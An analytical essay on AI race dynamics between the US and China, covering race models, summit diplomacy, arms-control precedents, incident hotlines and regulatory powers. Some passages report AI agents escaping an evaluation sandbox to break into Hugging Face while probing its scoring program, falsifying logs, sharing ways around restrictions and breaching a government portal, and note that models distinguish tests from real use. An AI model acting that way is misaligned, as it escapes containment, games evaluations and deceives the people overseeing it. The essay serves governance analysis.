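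Unlike the players in the example, governments watch each other and adjust their choices over time. If a country that slowed down could detect cheating early enough to rejoin the race without loss, its worst outcome would be −1 rather than −2, so it would lose nothing by trying. Verification therefore reduces the trust an agreement needs, and penalties reduce the gain from cheating. The example also leaves out that countries can slow down by degrees, that others may enter the race, and that the two sides rarely start from equal positions. It treats each government as a single player, although interests differ within a country. Companies may collect much of the gain from racing while the public bears most of the risk, and the officials who decide may leave office before the gains or harms arrive.

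Nobody knows the real numbers, so the example is mainly useful for showing which beliefs would have to change before a government that is racing today would want to stop.

### Published race models

The best-known formal model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

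Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can expect a payoff of s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. If it instead overtakes by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, it can expect about s − d. Overtaking is better when s is greater than d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as d/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

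A narrow lead is more dangerous between enemies than between competitors who could accept each other's success. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Doubling the lead allows full safety. If enmity rises to 1, the original lead allows a safety level of only 0.25, and the race ends in disaster three-quarters of the time.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is level with its rival has a reason to cut safety almost to nothing. This complicates an agreement, since governments would have to disclose a good deal to trust one another.

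Later work suggests that the result is less general. In an analysis by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), openness can raise or lower the risk, depending on the circumstances. It can lower the risk partly because a leader who overestimates a rival cuts corners unnecessarily. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had very few.

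The effect of a lead is also less simple than the formula suggests, because a wide lead lets the leader be cautious without necessarily making the whole race safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe pay more attention to the country that is behind. Careful work may give that country almost no chance of catching up, so it may take the largest risks.

These are models of incentives, and nobody has fitted them to a real race between AI powers. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the teams cannot negotiate.

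### The positions of Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down. Around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both presidents had rejected calls from within the US technology industry to slow AI development.

They differ more on global rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he also asked for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that stays "always under human control". The regulation he requested would leave China free to keep advancing.

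Trump has repeatedly rejected far-reaching international governance, arguing that it could hold the United States back against China. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also quotes him as saying that the technology is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements" that need careful management. His administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

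The two governments have put little in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that the White House and China's State Council issued in September. The texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a slightly more ambitious purpose, saying the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

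Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the meeting differently. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention joint rules, military AI or the pace of development. EconoTimes reports that in the Chinese foreign ministry's version, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", again without a specific mechanism.

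The American claims went further. At a press conference the next day, Trump said the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

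Bessent's two phrases describe very different commitments. The first would cover an automated system that shoots down an incoming missile, while the second would leave out most military uses of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin that day did produce a written declaration, but Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) lists its four points as UN reform, petroleum supply, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

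Trump opposes global rules that other countries could impose on American companies, but he has promised joint rules and is open to a bargain between the two leading powers. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News both presidents want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At home, his administration relies on an accord with leading AI companies, which agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

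In the two-country example, both leaders acknowledge some danger, but neither acts as though it outweighs the gain from racing. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who means that literally expects a very large prize, so he would need strong evidence of catastrophe, not just more trust in Xi, before accepting a slowdown. The military understanding is consistent with this, because neither government has much use for an AI system that can start a war without permission, and so each gives up little by renouncing one.

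### A US lead as a condition of safety

Many American officials would say the example treats the two racers too evenly. In their view, the world is safer if the United States stays ahead, so an agreement that narrowed its lead would increase the danger.

Bessent made this case to CNBC after Shenzhen, saying, "We must stay ahead." He called Chinese models dangerous and said that US companies at the frontier provide the best defence against them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he saw no conflict between this competition and the military understanding. The defensive argument has some merit. Anthropic's handling of Mythos gave software companies time to repair weaknesses before others could build a similar model, which a company that was behind could not have done.

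A lead can also give the leader time to be careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can be as careful as its lead allows. People who want a managed pace often propose keeping the lead large and then using part of it for safety. But a lead doesn't protect anyone from the leader's own accidents unless the leader uses it that way, and Bessent proposed only to keep it.

The critic Imran Khalid disputes the assumption that the danger comes from China. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), he describes how OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German software wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either incident. As worded,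 Bessent's claim that "any SI-based attack" comes from Chinese models is therefore wrong. Khalid's examples show that a model isn't safe just because it is American, but they don't show that Chinese developers are more careful.

Pursuing a lead also creates the kind of security dilemma Wendt describes. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington sees them as keeping a dangerous capability away from a rival, while to Beijing they look like an attempt to hold China back for good. Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. A day before the new rules, the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and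 supply chains, which Chinese officials could easily read as part of the same effort.

China is responding to US chip controls by making its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 processors that the US allows them to buy with a licence, because they are building up domestic suppliers, though he thinks those suppliers are probably many years behind. Trump raised an objection to his own policy when he said, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Chip controls probably slow China for now, but each year of domestic production leaves the United States with less to withhold or offer.

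The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. AI meets the second condition. The same data centre can train a model that repairs hospital software or one that breaks into it, and a foreign government watching from outside cannot tell which is being trained. It is still uncertain whether AI will favour attackers over defenders, and the answer may change from one model to the next.

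Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist who thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. That would suit the United States, but China would be accepting second place in return for greater safety, which makes sense only if its leaders think the danger is great or if they receive something else. Looser chip controls would be a natural concession, but they would shrink the lead that Bessent regards as protection. Someone who believes that only an American lead makes AI safe therefore has little to offer China in AI negotiations.

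### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

If neither government wants a slowdown under present conditions, perhaps only a disaster would change its mind. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues come close to this conclusion in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. They argue that better-designed summits cannot fix a conflict of interests. The United States can regulate its own industry whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller powers are anxious to keep their access to frontier technology and no longer want strict rules.

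A crisis could make rival governments more willing to agree by leaving less time for decisions, weakening those who normally block them, and making cooperation look like a way out. Possible triggers include a financial collapse caused by AI failures, the misuse of autonomous weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new capital rules for banks. They do not regard a crisis as desirable and acknowledge that crises produce governance "of some kind" more reliably than good governance.

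The policy analyst Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He thinks advocates wrongly treat the problem as one of coordination, which a clever enough design could solve to everyone's satisfaction. Even a perfect design would run into trouble, because diplomacy is slow and governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal subject. Once AI became politically important, heads of government took over from ministry advisers, reopened compromises the advisers had settled, and almost abandoned the law. An international treaty would take longer and involve more governments, so Leicht expects more of these reversals.

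He therefore expects agreements to be narrow and reactive. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one risk from one country and won support from the United States, China and Russia. He admits it did not last.

Like Wilkinson and colleagues, Leicht wants modular texts that leaders could adopt quickly, but they disagree about what else to build beforehand. He would keep proposals "in the drawer" and teach officials in countries such as Switzerland, Qatar and India enough about AI to be useful mediators. He regards new institutions as a poor use of effort because planners design them for a political climate that will soon be gone. Wilkinson and colleagues also want safety institutes with legal powers in an emergency, agreed conditions that activate those powers, and technical means to shut models down. They found that responses work best when they draw on existing institutions,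 expertise and monitoring.

The response to the 1986 Chernobyl accident suggests that preparing an agreement before a crisis helps governments act quickly after one. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines on the subject the year before. The broader Convention on Nuclear Safety, for which less had been prepared, took until 1994. It also helped in 1986 that an agency already existed that could call governments together.

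Governments do not always need a crisis before they reach an agreement. They agreed to keep Antarctica free of military activity in 1959, nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967 and biological weapons out of their arsenals in 1972, without first suffering a disaster in any of these fields. But most governments did not much want what they gave up in these three treaties, whereas both powers badly want frontier AI. A prior disaster may therefore matter more for agreeing to a slowdown than for banning a use that neither side values.

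Looking back from successful treaties also makes crises seem more likely to produce agreements than they are, because we can find an alarming event before almost any agreement and easily forget the ones that led to nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale.

The events of 2026 support a weaker version of the claim. By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, OpenAI's agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government portal, and other companies had reported similar incidents. KJZZ connects Trump's change of tone on guardrails with growing technology outages in the United States, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Alarm short of catastrophe therefore seems to have moved both governments, but so far only to talks, a reporting channel and unwritten promises. Nothing has yet disproved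 Leicht's view that meaningful agreement in advance is nearly impossible.

Relying on a crisis to produce an agreement has serious drawbacks. If an AI attack shut down hospitals in one country, its government might suspect the other. It would then fear AI more but trust its rival less. In the two-country example, raising the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40% lowers the confidence a government needs in its rival from 50% to 25%, but a government whose confidence had fallen to 20% would still race. Leaders under pressure also write bad agreements. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators pushed experts aside because the public wanted Germany punished.

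People who want a halt have a more basic objection, which is that the first real catastrophe may be one from which nobody recovers. Preparing for a crisis is worthwhile if smaller accidents come first, but they may not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly errors in military AI will happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or worsen a war.

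### The Baruch Plan

Governments failed to agree on nuclear controls in 1946, even though they had just seen what an atomic bomb does to a city. Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

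Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out controls afterwards.

Each proposal put the risk of the transition on the other side. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check whether anyone was secretly building more. In terms of the two-country example, each government was asking the other to slow down first and risk the worst result. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August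 1949.

A better sequence of steps might not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union was already working hard on its own bomb and objected to losing its veto. Stalin may never have intended to accept any arrangement that left his country without a bomb.

Frontier AI presents a similar difficulty. If inspection comes before limits, the United States keeps its lead while inspectors learn about China's laboratories. Reversing the order would require the United States to give up part of its lead before it can check what China is doing. Moving in small steps, with each side accepting some inspection and some limits at the same stage, would ease the problem. The gap between the two sides is also narrower than it was in 1946, because China already has advanced models and would not be accepting inspection with nothing of its own.

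### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships after the First World War. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American warships, finished or under construction, and naming the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. Three months later the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty that stopped most battleship construction for ten years. It fixed the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

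Leicht uses this treaty to show that reasoned argument is not enough. The war had been over for more than three years, and the race stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need of more ships. This fits his view that agreements follow incentives, but not a strict claim that only a crisis produces them. The governments were forced to negotiate by cost, not by a naval accident.

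The naval powers also had an easier problem than Baruch did. They all had large fleets already, so they could make cuts at the same time and none had to disarm first. Battleships took years to build in large shipyards and were very hard to hide, so the treaty needed no inspectors. But it did not limit the number of heavy cruisers, and countries turned to building those until another treaty limited them in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

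Large data centres are like battleships in that they are expensive and hard to hide. Better algorithms are more like the cruisers that navies kept building once battleships were limited, because they let the race continue where the limits do not apply. Governments that stopped building battleships saved money at once because the ships earned nothing, whereas AI companies sell what they build, and investors expect them to earn much more. A fall in those expectations could do more to bring about an agreement than another year of summits, but governments may also come to depend on the industry and protect it.

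Japan accepted a treaty ratio of three-fifths of the American total, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the ratio, and their resentment contributed to Japan's withdrawal. The United States has an estimated sixteen times as much compute as China, so a simple freeze would fix a far more unequal ratio than the one Japan eventually rejected. China would probably want room to catch up, or a concession as valuable to it as the fortification promise was to Japan.

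## Shared evidence of risk and channels for emergencies

Two governments that rely on different experts can easily put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 20%, a gap wide enough to keep both racing in the two-country example. Each may also suspect the other of choosing an estimate that suits its interests. A shared assessment of the risk could narrow the gap without eliminating it. With estimates of 15% and 20%, both would slow down if each were about 70% confident that the other would.

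An agreement with a trigger, an event that obliges the parties to act, requires them to agree more closely on the facts. Suppose two countries promise to slow down once any model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. If American testers think a Chinese model can do this and Chinese testers disagree, the countries won't agree on whether they have to slow down. The two governments can disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, as long as they agree on whether a model has this capability.

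The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had no such common ground. According to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reports that afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said it had protested against US restrictions. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, thinks Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They would probably treat an American government report on AI risk the same way.

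That November the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They presumably needed no shared evidence because each gave up little.

### What makes evidence credible to a rival

Rival governments can dismiss a risk report if one government chooses who writes it, but when every government chooses some of the writers, they may behave like national delegates. A common compromise is for governments to nominate advisers while an independent chair and a team of scientists control the text.

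A report based only on published research draws on less evidence than the companies have. Access to unreleased models and internal incident records would provide better evidence, but companies and rival governments would worry about spying. If the report also recommends policies, a government that dislikes them has a reason to attack the evidence. Leaving recommendations out makes the report easier to accept, but someone else then has to decide what to do about its findings.

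Scientists from rival states have produced joint evidence before. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Within eight weeks they agreed on a design for a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and negotiations on a test ban began that autumn. In January 1959 the Americans brought data from new underground explosions suggesting that small tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet delegates saw this as an attempt to reopen a settled question. AI changes much faster than seismology, so AI experts would need to agree from the start on how to revise their findings.

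### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers decide the content. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend policies.

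The International AI Safety Report was first published in full in January 2025. A second edition, by more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026. The team published two shorter updates in between because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The second edition warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous behaviour before release. This could make test results an unreliable trigger for any agreement that depends on them.

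The International AI Safety Report depends largely on published work and on what developers choose to disclose, because its writers have no right to inspect a company. Its latest full edition also predates both Mythos and the Hugging Face incident. The bigger difficulty for an agreement is political, since the US government withheld its support from the second edition while China backed it.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals. The secretary-general selects them from an open call, with at most two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appoints them. Their yearly report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. It covers benefits and economic effects as well as risks, but the panel's mandate excludes military AI. The members started only in February 2026,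 and the UN scheduled their first report for that July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for its member states.

Nearly every country has a say in choosing the UN panel, so it has a stronger claim to represent the world than Bengio's group. Bengio's group has a longer record and concentrates on the systems that a slowdown would limit. The UN panel excludes military AI, which probably made it easier to create but leaves out the attacks that rival governments fear most. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members, but only Paraguay joined it, and 117 countries voted in favour.

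American scientists take part in both projects, so a future administration could draw on them without starting again. Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments could ask a small group of scientists from both countries to answer a few factual questions, such as whether current models can break into well-defended networks unaided. The answers would cover less than a world report but might be enough for a first trigger.

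### What the safety institutes tested together

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. In 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, formed a network of these institutes. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network replaced "AI safety" in its name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science".

In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method led to different scores. The second exercise covered ten languages. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated graders. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, including on fraud,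 data leaks and cyberattacks. The testers found that they had to read an agent's steps as well as score the outcome, because an agent that fails due to a faulty tool can look safer than it is.

These are modest findings about mostly harmless models, but they're useful for drafting an agreement. Suppose the parties must act when a model completes 50% of a set of tasks. One laboratory measures 48%, and another, which allows more attempts, measures 53%. Each government will prefer the result that suits it unless they have already agreed on how to run the test.

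American and Chinese testers could run the same test on a model with published weights without revealing any secrets to each other. If their results matched, they would have some reason to trust each other's reports on models that only one side can examine.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

Evidence that takes months to gather is little use to a government that has just discovered an intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

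If the target had been a hospital network in China and the timeline had been the same, the US government could not have warned Beijing for the first nine days, because even OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its agents. The first message would have had to come from Beijing, asking whether the United States was responsible. American officials would then have needed a way to check with every company that might be involved, within hours if possible.

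Chinese officials would have wanted to know at least:

- whether the attack came from a company's test, from criminals or from the US government, and how sure the Americans were;
- whether any agents were still running, including copies on rented computers elsewhere, and who could stop them;
- which systems the agents had reached, and whether they had taken or changed any data;
- how to recognise and block any remaining traffic;
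- what the Americans still did not know, and when they would send more.

METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. That conclusion would have been reassuring, but it came weeks too late, and Beijing would have had to take an American organisation's word for it. The first explanation could also have been wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A useful channel therefore has to allow for corrections, and officials should expect to send them.

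The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who sees a hotline as "a step in the right direction" but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate. Australia was in a similar position when an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. Australia is not part of the US-China channel, so it would need its own arrangement.

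### The dialogue and channel between Washington and Beijing

Alarm over Mythos revived the idea of an emergency line in spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

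The first round took place in New York in September, as part of trade talks. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. Follow-up work will also go through the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue therefore involves senior officials who already meet regularly, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it, and the current trade truce needs renewing by 10 January.

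The September texts each give the channel a single sentence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American version, which promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text but "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the American phrase to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the United States could count that meeting as the exchange, while China might still expect a separate round.

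The White House said both governments had agreed to use the name "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name hardly matters, but an emergency message needs much clearer language than this.

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrases him as saying that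 either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents.

Bessent's plan for exchanges on testing goes further than the September texts. Gilad Abiri goes further still in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

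The Shenzhen summit produced no published procedure for the channel. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN then reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of talks, but its article, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, is the only source for the date. It is unclear whether they met that day. The presidents expect to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What the channel leaves undefined

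Neither text defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Stan reports that before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. However, each government decides for itself what threatens its security.

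The experts VOA interviewed differ on which incidents would trigger notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect notice when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese site, the intrusion there would have met Triolo's standard at once, while officials applying Chan's might have waited to see how much damage it caused.

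A low threshold for notification produces more false alarms, but it gives the other side time to act. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks show one way to set a threshold when facts are scarce. A government asks whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours of that assessment. Similar questions would work for AI agents, with the question about spread abroad replaced by one about access to foreign computers.

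Triolo also points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and set no deadline for a reply.

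Military AI complicates emergency communication because an official who discovers an intrusion may not know whether a company or an army is behind it. The Chinese and US militaries have their own crisis talks, and their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The military and civilian channels therefore need to pass messages to each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that anything affecting nuclear command go straight to both leaders.

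### Hotlines and accident notices

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The two governments signed a short memorandum in June 1963, and the link opened that August. They used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders thought writing would cause fewer misunderstandings, and each side wrote in its own language. The memorandum obliged each government to keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not specify when leaders should use it. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the two sides exchanged about 20 messages, and the Americans used the link to explain the movements of their fleet.

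A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each to notify the other of certain nuclear accidents. The 1986 convention on early notification extended the idea to civilian accidents and to many countries. It lists the facilities it covers and the facts a notice must contain, including the time, place, likely cause and expected course of the accident. Countries must name contact points, and the International Atomic Energy Agency must keep its own open around the clock.

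| Channel | When to use it | Who receives the message | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Leaders decide | The other head of government | Prompt delivery |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained or accidental event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | The other government | Immediately |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may affect safety in another country | Affected countries, directly or through the atomic energy agency | "Forthwith" |
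| US-China AI channel, 2026 | An "incident", with no public definition | Not public | "Promptly", in Sputnik's paraphrase of Bessent |

The US-China channel most resembles the 1963 hotline, and a line with few rules can still be useful when leaders want to talk. The 1986 convention is a better model for accidents at companies because it requires governments to report, and officials who fear embarrassment will look for a reason to wait. But instruments in other countries can detect radiation, while investigators may struggle to trace an AI agent that uses rented computers in several countries. An AI convention therefore could not count as much on other countries to notice an accident that a government had kept quiet.

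### Late notice, silence and edited reports

An emergency channel has failed if the other government learns of an incident from victims in its own country or from the news. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Radiation alarms sounded at a Swedish power plant on 28 April, and the Soviet government did not announce the accident until that evening. If an AI company keeps honest records, governments can detect such delays by comparing the time the company first knew of an incident with the time of the first notice.

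Governments sometimes decline calls to show displeasure. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that regular military talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. If an AI emergency channel closed during a political crisis, it would be unavailable when officials were most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The two governments could promise to keep it open even if they suspend other contacts, though nothing would force them to do so.

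When a communication channel is used often, silence on it is easier to notice. Operators of the Moscow–Washington link exchanged test messages every hour. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. A monthly exchange about minor incidents would be an easy way to start, and it would show each side whether the other had competent people on duty.

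Scientific reports can fail because governments edit them. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. In 2014 they removed several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. This process makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later, but it lets a few governments remove facts that might oblige them to act. For AI, a safer arrangement would let governments comment in public while the scientists decide the final text. Readers could then compare the drafts and see what a government wanted to remove.

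## Powers each government needs over its own AI companies

A treaty on frontier AI would bind governments, but companies train the models. If the United States promised to limit training, OpenAI and Google would not have to comply until American law required it. Passing and applying such a law can take years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that opened private chemical plants to inspectors until October 1998, and inspectors first visited those plants in 2000. A similar delay would be long for frontier AI, where the best model on the market as recently as December 2023 was GPT-4.

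A government needs to be able to see what its companies are building, test their models, stop dangerous work, and penalise companies that break the rules. In December 2026, governments can compel the following:

| Government | See | Test | Stop | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (in force) | Documents and reports of serious incidents | The Commission can run its own evaluations | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
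| US federal government | No general duty to report | Voluntary, before release | No general power over frontier models | General laws only, such as those on unfair business practices |
| California (in force) | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Companies test themselves | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Safety plans and incident reports | Companies test themselves | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
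| China (in force, for services open to the public) | Registration, and explanations of data and algorithms on request | Security assessment before launch | Suspension of the service | Fines, mainly under data and cybersecurity laws |

Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, so American developers may soon answer to three state governments while owing Washington very little.

### Seeing and testing

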